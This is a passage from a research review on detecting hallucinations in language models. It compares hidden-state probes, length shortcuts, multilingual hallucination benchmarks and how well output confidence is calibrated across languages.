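Orgad and colleagues let models write replies of any length and tested probes at every layer and token. The signal was strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B on trivia, the AUROC rose from 71% at the last token of the reply to 85% at the last token of the exact answer. On mathematics questions, it rose from 74% to 92%. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, the gain was only two points. Finding the exact answer in the reply takes an additional step, for which Orgad and colleagues used another language model.

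| Method | What it estimates | Token | Layer | Needs answers marked right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Truth of a statement | Last | Best of five, from the middle to the last | Yes |
| Mass-mean probe | Truth of a statement | Full stop | A middle layer | Yes |
| EigenScore | Disagreement among ten answers | Last of each answer | Middle | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | High or low semantic entropy | Last of the question or of the answer | All tried, middle to late ones best | No |
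| Probe of Orgad and colleagues | Correctness of an answer | Last of the exact answer | Best on held-out data | Yes |

Researchers still use SAPLMA, the oldest of these methods. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, retrained it from its original code and data and got nearly the same results. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring every option and picking the one with the highest score. Other recent methods try to work without labels or repeated answers. *D-Score* (2026), for example, uses the shape of the path that hidden states follow during a single pass to detect hallucinations. LLM-Check, an earlier detector of this type, did poorly when Cho and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA with GPT-2-Large. Its best AUROC was 53%, compared with 79% for a method that used labels.

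### Is one layer enough?

The best layer depends on the model. SAPLMA did best at layer 20 of 32 in OPT and at layer 16 in Llama 2. In tests by Cho and colleagues, results peaked well before the last layer in the larger models, but at the last layer in the three GPT-2 models.

The best layer also changes with the data. On sentences that OPT generated, layer 28 was best, with an AUROC of 76%. Layer 20, which had done best on the ready-made statements, reached 72%, and the middle layer reached 66%. Azaria and Mitchell could not explain the shift.

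The last layer can be less informative about whether an answer is right because the model computes the next token directly from it. At the end of a long answer, that token may be a full stop or a linking word that has little to do with correctness. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is why their probes often worked best at intermediate layers for long answers, while later layers did better for short ones. Chen and colleagues also found that EigenScore worked clearly worse with the first and last layers than with the middle ones. For OPT's own sentences, however, the last layer was practically as good as layer 28.

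The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal immediately after the question, which probably reflects whether the model can answer it. The signal then faded, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, at the end. A probe at the wrong token may also detect something other than truth. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

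This suggests that a single hidden state misses information, which is why newer detectors combine many layers. But each layer only updates the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers should contain much the same information. Cho and colleagues compared the weights of probes at different layers and found that the layers formed blocks. Within a block, the weights had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. Marks and Tegmark saw the same overall pattern at any layer from the early middle to the late middle of the network.

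A probe's accuracy can still change a lot within four layers, even in the middle of the network. When Servedio and colleagues tested SAPLMA on statements about companies, its accuracy with Llama 2 was 70% at layer 24, 83% at layer 20 and 87% at layer 16. Two probes with similar weights may also make different mistakes, and combining them helps only if they do. The evidence supports choosing the right region of the network rather than searching for one perfect layer, and checking that choice again whenever the type of question changes.

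### What happens on a new dataset

Some early probes transferred well to different kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Accuracy was above 95% in both of the larger Llama 2 models. But the test statements were short and clear, and the models almost certainly had the information needed to classify them as true or false.

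Transfer is much weaker between ordinary question sets. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten English datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance under a generous scoring method that counted a reversed signal as a success, but a simple score based on the model's output usually did as well. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

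Cho and colleagues' probes failed more sharply on new datasets. They had AUROCs of 80% to 97% on TruthfulQA, but when trained on that dataset alone, they averaged only 39% to 66% on three others. On HaluEval, which has a different format, they scored below 50%, meaning they rated wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 99%, so the signal was present, but its direction was almost unrelated to the one learned from TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets at once raised AUROC on a held-out dataset to between 73% and 91% in the five larger models, but barely helped the smallest GPT-2.

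It is unclear from such failures what a probe has learned. Marks and Tegmark's tests with negated statements show that probes trained on true and false statements must use more than the plausibility of the text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is a likely word at that point. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of such statements, while the truth probes could handle negation if their training data included it. The truth probes may instead detect a close association, such as the one between Beijing and China, or successful recall of a fact. Orgad and colleagues found better transfer between sets of factual questions, which would fit a signal for recall.

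Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot separate truth from common belief. TruthfulQA can, because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and probes do well on it. Cho and colleagues also found that pushing the hidden states of Qwen2-7B along the direction they had identified changed the share of wrong answers from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the probes detect something related to correctness, but the poor transfer suggests that part of what they learn is specific to the dataset.

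Simple features of the dataset can mislead a probe. SAPLMA's false statements came from random substitutions, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues object that models rarely generate such odd sentences, so a probe that detects them may not detect realistic errors. They built a harder test by choosing false statements to which the model assigned high probability and dropping facts it did not seem to have learned. They also collected answers generated by the models. The earlier findings held only in part, and the probes still had difficulty with the generated answers.

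Kossen and colleagues found a different shortcut. Their probes did suspiciously well on a biomedical dataset, even when they used very early layers. The dataset had many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the type of question. Similarly, a probe trained on correctness might learn which subjects a model is good at, which would help little on new subjects.

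This may explain why semantic entropy probes transferred better. When Kossen and colleagues tested on a dataset left out of training, these probes beat probes trained on correctness by an average of 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On familiar datasets, the two types performed about equally. Neither matched methods that sample ten answers, which take more computation but do not depend on a training set in the same way. Applying a detector trained on English questions to questions in another language involves a similar change of data.

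Probes are also better at finding some errors than others. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each type from a single answer. The probes easily recognised questions that drew many different answers, with AUROCs of 84% to 90%, but did much worse on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, at 59% to 67%. The strong results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this because those probes judged answers supplied by the dataset, so the results don't show how well probes detect a model's own confident errors.

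### Answer length as a shortcut

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a detector can do well by measuring length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors with scores that use nothing but the number of tokens. These are average AUROCs on three English question sets, with another language model judging which answers were correct:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
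|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 67% | 69% |
| Average length of ten answers | 72% | 71% |
| EigenScore | 75% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | 77% | 73% |

Average answer length came within three points of EigenScore on Llama and beat it on Mistral. EigenScore also correlated strongly with answer length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral), so much of what it measures may be length. Semantic entropy correlated less with length (0.44 and 0.63) and outperformed average length on both models.

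A common way of marking answers exaggerates how well EigenScore detects hallucinations. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference, and a typical rule counts a score below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Mertzon", the reply "The seat of Irion County is the town of Mertzon" has one matching word out of ten and scores 0.18. The rule marks this correct answer as a hallucination, so a detector that flags long answers is scored as right for flagging it. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L with the language-model judge, EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 82% to 66% for Mistral and from 76% to 69% for Llama, using prompts without solved examples. Chen and colleagues had used ROUGE-L for some of their original results, along with a measure of sentence similarity.

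Answer length is most useful for detecting hallucinations when it varies a lot. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only length had an AUC of 84%, and adding confidence and details of the question raised it to just 86%. For narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length was useless, with an AUC of 45%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% for the longest, but length did not explain the performance of every detector in that study.

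*The Illusion of Progress* did not test probes trained on labelled answers, and these probes seem to depend less on length. In Cho and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, length alone gave an AUROC of only 54%, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered their probe's score by about one point. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length, and its detector, the Latent Critic, had an AUROC of at least 95% in each. But length may explain part of the 99% that Cho and colleagues got on HaluEval, where hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

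A detector that relies on answer length will not work well across models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) gave several models the same trivia questions and prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 averaged 24.5 tokens per answer, compared with 5.5 for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. A threshold set on the Mistral model would flag many of Llama's answers because they are longer. The same could happen between languages, because a Bengali answer usually takes more tokens than an English answer with the same meaning.

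## Do models hallucinate more outside English, and how is that known?

Models usually make more errors in languages with little training text, such as Icelandic and Basque, than in English. The size of the gap is much less certain. One study found several times as many errors in Icelandic as in English, while another found no link between a language's error rate and its amount of text. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers label answers and what they count. Researchers also test detectors against these labels, so labeling mistakes affect comparisons of detectors across languages.

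### Answering from a supplied text

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) reports the largest gap. It used the MultiWikiQHalluA benchmark to test five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Each model answered 1,000 questions per language. Every question came with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer word for word, so the test measures faithfulness to a source, not recall of facts. A small classifier then labelled each token of the model's answer as supported or unsupported.

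These are the results for three of the models. Each cell gives the share of answers with at least one flagged token, then the share of all tokens flagged:

| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Cogito 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% / 3% | 2% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| German | 17% / 9% | 4% / 3% | 6% / 5% |
| Danish | 52% / 17% | 12% / 8% | 9% / 7% |
| Icelandic | 60% / 36% | 26% / 17% | 18% / 18% |

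To train the classifier, Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini insert a false fact, date or number into correct answers and mark the changes. This needs no human annotators, so they could produce training data for 215 languages. The best classifier labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German. But they warn that it may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages, where the training data is noisier. Some of the errors it flagged in Icelandic may therefore be false alarms.

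### Long answers in 30 languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), a much larger study, found no such pattern. Its test of long answers used 51,133 questions that GPT-4 wrote about Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. Eleven open models from six families, with up to 9 billion parameters each, answered them. A detector based on Llama 3 8B then compared each answer with the article and flagged hallucinated tokens. The detector was trained on about 30,000 English examples with artificial errors, machine-translated into each language.

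The detector makes mistakes, so the study corrects for them using its precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated) and its recall $R$ (the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags):

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

Here $H$ is the number of flagged tokens and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Then 80 of the flags are correct. These are half of all hallucinated tokens, so the estimate is 160 hallucinated tokens, or 16% of the total.

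The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. By language, the rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%). Rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

Hebrew's position at the top depends heavily on the correction. The detector found only 33% of the test errors in Hebrew, so the formula multiplies the Hebrew flag rate by 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Without the correction, the detector flags about 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, a gap of less than two percentage points instead of eleven.

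The correction may also make all the rates too high, because a detector's precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its precision is 91% on a test where 40% of tokens are hallucinated, but only 57% where 8% are. Using the 91% figure to correct the second case would give an estimated hallucination rate of 13% instead of 8%. GPT-4 had inserted several types of error into each short test passage, so errors were probably more common there than in real answers.

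For five languages, ul Islam and colleagues also paid people to label the test passages. Estimates based on these labels correlated strongly (0.83) with those based on GPT-4's labels. But replacing GPT-4's labels with human ones lowers every German estimate by about a quarter and raises every Turkish one by about 11%, which is enough to change the order of languages with similar rates. The human labels were also not fully independent of GPT-4, because the study admitted only annotators who reached 40% agreement with it on a trial set.

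The study's 30 languages do not include English, so it cannot show whether models hallucinate more outside English. It also left out Amharic, Hausa, Tamil and Aymara because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. A link between scarce text and errors would probably be clearest in languages like these. Each language had its own articles and questions, which may have been easier in Sindhi than in Hebrew.

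Models that officially support more languages had higher hallucination rates (a correlation of 0.88), but this result comes from a handful of model families and only just reached statistical significance. Smaller models also hallucinated more overall.

### Wrong answers and wrong words

The share of answers that contain an error can differ widely from the share of words that are wrong. If half of a model's answers each have one wrong word in twenty, 50% of the answers contain an error but only 2.5% of the words are wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong from start to finish and the rest are correct, both shares are 10%. In MultiWikiQHalluA, the smallest model's share of wrong tokens (words or parts of words) was twice as high in Icelandic as in Danish, but its share of answers with an error was only slightly higher. The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. In Icelandic,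 Qwen3 14B had a slightly lower share of wrong tokens than Cogito 32B but more answers with an error.

Counting errors per answer gives a third result. The models that ul Islam and colleagues tested wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, although the rate per token was no higher.

Tokenisation is a further complication, because tokenisers usually split the same sentence into more tokens in low-resource languages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of each other, it will flag about 10% of correct ten-token answers and 18% of correct twenty-token ones. Thoresen and Smart suspect that extra tokens also raise the token rate. That would happen if tokenisers split wrong words, such as rare names, into more pieces than the words around them.

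The Mu-SHROOM competition (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) allows a comparison of the two measures in more languages. Teams had to find the hallucinated parts of answers in 14 languages. The organisers generated several answers to each question with open models, then chose one that seemed to contain an error. At least three annotators marked the fewest characters that needed changing to correct it. Because of this selection, the main dataset cannot be used to estimate the share of answers that are wrong, but the organisers also checked 100 random outputs in each of nine languages.

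*UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) reports a baseline score that gives the share of wrong text in the main dataset. The baseline marks every character as wrong, so its overlap with the annotators' marks is the share of the answer that they marked.

| Language | Factual errors in 100 random outputs | Text marked wrong in selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97 | 36% |
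| Chinese | 96 | 48% |
| Finnish | 87 | 49% |
| Czech | 82 | 26% |
| Catalan | 79 | 24% |
| Italian | 70 | 28% |
| Spanish | 66 | 19% |
| French | 57 | 45% |
| Basque | 46 | 37% |

French had fewer errors than Catalan but almost twice the share of wrong text. The columns describe different samples, so the organisers' selection may explain some of this difference. Neither column follows the amount of training text, since Chinese is near the top of both. The competition used 38 models in all, and the models and questions differed between languages, so these figures do not isolate the effect of language. Basque had the fewest factual errors, but it also had 68 fluency errors, far more than any other language, and a garbled sentence may not contain a clear claim to mark as false.

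Annotators also disagreed about where errors begin and end. Their marks overlapped by 87% in Italian but 49% in English, partly because English had more annotators. The choice of boundaries affects the measured share of wrong text much more than it affects a judgement of whether the answer is right.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label short answers is to match them to a reference, but this can mark a correct answer wrong because it spells a name in an unexpected way. Such errors could explain some of the accuracy that models lost in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu when Datta and colleagues tested them on translated questions, but they could hardly explain the loss in German.

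More lenient matching can change results a great deal. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 10,265 questions in English and four Indian languages. The average score rose from 0.23 to 0.385 out of 1 with approximate matching and a correction for language. *FactNet* (2026) loosens matching more selectively, by converting dates and units to a common format and accepting known alternative names. It also leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate. GPT-4o refused 2.1% of questions in the first of its three groups of languages and 3.5% in the last, so counting refusals as errors would have widened the gap slightly.

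Inserting errors into correct text avoids the matching problem, because researchers know what is wrong. Ralethe and Buys (2026), in *Multi-Hall-SA*, did this for isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They took statements from South African government websites and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make the same change in English and the other language. In one example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. The test has 3,500 statements per language, half of them false.

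Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters detected up to 23.6% fewer of these errors in the South African languages than in English. Giving the models relevant knowledge reduced the gap by 59.4% on average. The benchmark measures how well models detect errors, not how often they hallucinate in these languages. But it does show a risk in using models as judges, because a judge that misses more errors in isiZulu will make other models look more truthful in isiZulu than they are. The false alarms in Icelandic have the opposite effect.

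Artificial errors also have drawbacks. When native or near-native speakers reviewed 2,000 of Ralethe and Buys's statement pairs, both reviewers accepted 90% and both rejected 8%. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those models make naturally. Annotators for the 30-language study thought that 47% of the errors GPT-4 inserted were unlikely to fool a reader. That study's detector, trained on similar errors, did much worse against human labels than against GPT-4's labels.

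A language model can also judge real answers directly, but its judgment may depend on the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same content in up to 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and was worst in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem.

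Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human judgements would show how far to trust it in a given language, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that did not do this. In one study that did, the judge's verdicts agreed poorly with human judgements in Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi and Odia.

### The same questions in five languages

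Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, avoided several of these problems. They had professionals translate TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Every model therefore answered the same questions in each language. They scored the answers in three ways:

| Truthfulness | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
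|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, six models | 58% | 58% | 57% | 58% | 52% |
| Automatic judge, six models | 77% | 72% | 69% | 67% | 55% |
| Human rating, Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 73% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| Human rating, Llama 3 70B | 67% | 70% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Human rating, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 61% | 63% | 51% | 34% |

All the models in the table had been tuned to follow instructions. The multiple-choice score is the share of probability a model gives to the true reference answers rather than the false ones. The judge, a Gemma model trained for the task, rated answers the models wrote themselves. Its ratings matched human judgments far better than the multiple-choice scores did, though agreement was lower in Basque (0.60) than in the other languages (0.70 to 0.75).

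Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than expected. This holds for the multiple-choice scores and for Gemma outside Basque, but not for Llama 3 8B, whose human rating in Basque was half that in English. People rated only 100 questions per model and language, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not a drop of 33 points.

Six base models without instruction tuning seemed to reverse the pattern, with the judge rating them 46% truthful in English and 54% in Galician. But TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the base models gave more uninformative answers of this kind in Galician. Counting refusals as hallucinations would instead bias the comparison against Galician.

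Calvo Figueras and colleagues also tested whether machine translation could replace professional translation. A bad translation can make a question unanswerable, for example by turning the "seat" of Irion County into a chair. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the questions, average scores stayed within about a point of those from the professional translation. About 100 labels changed in each experiment, often because a synonym turned a true answer into a false one or the reverse, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The result may not apply to languages that Claude translates less well than Basque.

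### Which differences hold up

The drop in Basque is the best-supported finding, because all three scoring methods show it for instruction-tuned models and it does not depend on an automatic judge or machine translation. The Icelandic result for the smallest Qwen model also holds up under a high assumed rate of false alarms. The classifier flagged 60% of that model's answers in Icelandic, compared with 7% in English. It also flagged 18% of Cogito 32B's Icelandic answers. Even if all of those were false alarms and the classifier were equally prone to them on Qwen's answers, about half of Qwen's Icelandic answers would still have to contain a real error to reach 60%. Clumsy Icelandic from such a small model could cause extra false alarms, but they would have to be very common to close the gap with English.

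For the larger models, false alarms could explain most of the difference between Icelandic and English. Gemma 2 27B's truthfulness dropped much less in Basque than Llama 3 8B's did, so the gap seems to depend heavily on the model. Most of these models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may have smaller gaps.

The evidence does not show that hallucinations increase steadily as training text becomes scarcer. The 30-language study found no such trend, but it could not rule one out because its detector was too uneven and its selection of languages too limited. Precise rankings of languages are even less reliable because they change with how hallucination is measured and how detector errors are corrected.

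## How much worse does output confidence become outside English?

Output confidence is usually a poorer guide to correctness outside English, but estimates of how much poorer vary widely. Calibration error was five times as high outside English in one model and almost unchanged in others. Most studies also found that confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably outside English, sometimes even in models whose calibration was about as good as in English.

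### Eight model families

Zhou and colleagues tested open models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on multiple-choice questions that people had translated. One set, MMMLU, has exam questions in 15 languages. The other, Belebele, has reading-comprehension questions in 122. Every prompt included eight solved examples in the language of the question. These are the MMMLU results, where "other" is the average over the 14 languages besides English:

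| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other | AUROC, English | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

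AUROC fell outside English in all eight families, by 6 to 16 points. ECE changed less consistently. LLaMA3's ECE rose fivefold, mainly because it was so low in English, and was still the third lowest of the eight in the other languages. Qwen3's ECE rose by only 1.6 points while its AUROC fell by 9, so a developer who checked only calibration would miss most of the loss. Olmo3 was badly calibrated everywhere, and slightly worse in English.

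Lower accuracy could explain much of the fall in AUROC. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and no confidence score can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Suppose a model always answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, and its confidence score separated the two groups perfectly. At LLaMA3's English accuracy of 61%, its AUROC would be 89%. At LLaMA3's average accuracy in the other languages, 41%, its AUROC would be 76%, because nearly half of the right answers would be guesses. That is a drop of 13 points, compared with LLaMA3's actual drop of 16. The comparison is rough because real models also have partial knowledge, but it suggests that confidence became less useful largely because accuracy fell.

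In the extreme case, Yoruba, LLaMA3 had a low ECE of 8.2% but an accuracy of only 27%. Assigning 27% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.199, hardly worse than LLaMA3's 0.194.

Including Yoruba also makes average calibration look unrelated to the amount of training text. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's mean ECE was 23.0% in the six low-resource languages (26.0% without Yoruba) and 23.8% in the eight high-resource languages other than English. Even with Yoruba included, AUROC was lower for low-resource languages (61%) than for high-resource ones (66%), as expected. On Belebele, which has many more languages, AUROC also tended to rise with a language's share of web pages (a rank correlation of 0.66).

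The direction of the calibration error also differed between models. On Belebele, LLaMA3's average confidence was 58% and its accuracy 69%, while Aya's average confidence was 83% and its accuracy 68%. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and mostly underconfident elsewhere, so a confidence threshold set in English would reject many of its correct answers in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English, and many of its wrong answers would pass unless the threshold allowed for this.

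LLaMA3's results in Chinese look suspicious. Its accuracy was 23%, no better than guessing, although Chinese is a high-resource language. This may point to a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Its ECE of 42% is higher than its accuracy, so it must have been overconfident on many questions. That ECE is hard to reconcile with its Brier score of 0.196. At this accuracy, a score with no ranking ability gets a Brier score of about 0.18, and a gap of 0.42 should add at least 0.42² = 0.18, for a total of about 0.36 or more. LLaMA3's figures for Arabic are similarly inconsistent. Leaving out Chinese only lowers the average ECE outside English to about 22%, but the fivefold gap deserves some caution.

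### Answers without options

Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on questions without answer options. MKQA has factual questions, and MGSM has mathematics problems that the model solves with a chain of thought. They compared four confidence scores, including the margin, which is the average difference in probability between the two likeliest tokens at each step. The table shows the ECE for each score:

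| Score | MKQA, English | MKQA, other | MGSM, English | MGSM, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.5% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| Margin | 10.6% | 34.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| P(True) | 19.2% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Verbalised confidence | 26.9% | 41.1% | 12.8% | 23.8% |

The gap between English and the other languages was 11 to 25 points in every case except P(True) on mathematics, where it was less than two points. A developer who can choose which confidence score to use may therefore avoid much of the loss outside English on some tasks.

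LLaMA3 was overconfident on the Bengali mathematics problems, although it had been underconfident elsewhere. It solved only 18% of them, and its perplexity score had an ECE of 69%, which is possible at that accuracy only if its confidence was far too high. Chain of thought may be part of the reason, as with the models that Welch and colleagues tested.

Some of the gap on MKQA may come from how answers were marked. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer, which could lower measured accuracy and make the model look overconfident. This is less of a problem for the mathematics answers, which are numbers.

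### Nine methods in 22 languages

Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine methods in 22 languages, from high- to low-resource. The models reasoned at length before answering questions from two human-curated datasets, and the study did not rely on language-model judges.

Methods that use token probabilities did best in smaller models, while verbalised confidence did better in larger ones. A ranking of methods from small models may therefore not hold for large ones, and a study that tests only one method could overstate or understate how much less reliable a model's confidence becomes in another language.

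Uncertainty estimates were less reliable in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but this gap closed when the models reasoned in English while the questions stayed in the original language. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the language a model writes in than on the language of the question.

### Models trained to return probabilities

The main evidence against a large gap comes from decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Software then acts directly on those probabilities. For example, a safety filter may block a request if the probability that it is harmful exceeds a threshold. Results for decision models may not apply to chatbots, because decision models are trained specifically for this task and can choose a wrong option but can't invent an answer that isn't on the list.

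Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters, all near the top of a public leaderboard in November 2026. They compared English with 13 other languages on matched versions of the same questions. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. The average drop was 3.5 points, ranging from 1.6 in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. Confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so the models became slightly more overconfident. AUROC fell from 88.9% to 86.7% on average, and from 89.5% to 85.3% in Tamil.

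Average calibration in the other languages was close to that in English, but whether it was better or worse depends on how one computes the average. When Du and colleagues calculated ECE for each benchmark and then averaged, it was 7.2% in English and between 7.3% (Spanish) and 9.8% (Thai) in the other languages. When they pooled all the questions in a language first, ECE was 5.2% in English and averaged 4.1% in the other languages. Pooling can hide errors, because overconfidence on one task cancels out underconfidence on another. Both calculations also included some questions that differed between languages. Even so, neither shows a gap close to LLaMA3's.

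Small losses still matter when software uses a fixed threshold. For each model, Du and colleagues chose a threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were correct in English. With the same thresholds, accuracy averaged 92.6% in the other languages and was 90.0% in Tamil, where accepted answers were wrong twice as often as in English. A separate threshold for each language could restore 95% accuracy, but the models then accepted only 73% of answers on average outside English and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

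Results were worse than average on knowledge questions, which are the most relevant to hallucination. Accuracy on these questions fell by 6.5 points, but confidence fell by only 3.3. In Tamil, overconfidence on them grew by 8.4 points. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so calibration stayed about the same.

The measured gap also depends on whether people or a language model translated the questions. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on questions that people had translated or written, but by only 0.6 on those that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. Differences in tasks and languages could explain this, so they also tested the models on both translations of the same questions. On Belebele, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% with the language model's translations and 94.1% with the human ones. Human translations may contain more mistakes, or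 language models may produce wording that other models find easier. Either way, using machine translation can make the gap look smaller. A language model translated about a fifth of the matched non-English questions in the main comparison, so that comparison may somewhat understate the losses.

Fine-tuning partly explains the good calibration. Du and colleagues measured the confidence of an untuned Gemma 4 model from its option probabilities, much as Zhou and colleagues had done with older models. Its average ECE outside English was 17.1%, and its confidence was nearly the same in every language, although its accuracy was lower outside English. After they fine-tuned it on decision tasks, the ECE fell to about 10%.

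### Stated percentages and hedging words

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, made an early comparison of verbalised confidence across languages. They used questions on trivia, mathematics, common sense and science in English, French, Japanese, Chinese and Thai. These are the average results for the percentages stated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

| | English | French | Japanese | Chinese | Thai |
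|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 70.6% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| ECE | 19.0% | 26.5% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 36.7% |

The percentages ranked answers about as well in Thai as in English, but in Thai they were much further from the actual accuracy. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, as its calibration held up and its ranking got worse. Llama 3.1 was more like the first case, with similar ranking across languages but worse calibration in some. Averaged over token probability, P(True) and stated percentages, its AUROC was between 64% and 68% in every language, while its ECE was about 23% in English and French and about 34% in the other three.

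The design of the test may explain why ranking held up better here than in Zhou and colleagues' study. Xue and colleagues translated the questions with GPT-4 and discarded those whose translations did not match in meaning. This cut the trivia set from 2,000 to 1,238 questions and may have removed some that were hard to express in Thai or Japanese. Lucky guesses are also rarer on open trivia and mathematics questions than on multiple-choice ones, so lower accuracy should reduce AUROC less.

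Xue and colleagues also wrote questions about the culture, history and geography of places where each language is spoken. The models' accuracy and confidence scores on these questions were best in the local language. Benchmarks translated from English contain few such questions, so they may exaggerate the advantage of English for local topics.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in seven high-resource languages: English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option was the best-calibrated score. Agreement among ten samples came second, hedging words such as "probably" third, and stated percentages last. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five and were sometimes below 25%, the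 expected accuracy of a blind guess among four options.

Calibration was best in English when averaged over models and methods, and the difference between English and each other language was statistically significant except for French. Language was still associated with calibration after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Lower accuracy may explain much of the fall in AUROC on such tests, but it does not seem to explain all the calibration gap.

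Calculating the ECE of a hedge requires deciding what probability it expresses. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying certainty in each language. Seven to ten native speakers per language then gave the lowest and highest probability each answer seemed to express. When a tested model used a new hedge, the researchers estimated its probability from the ratings of the most similar phrases.

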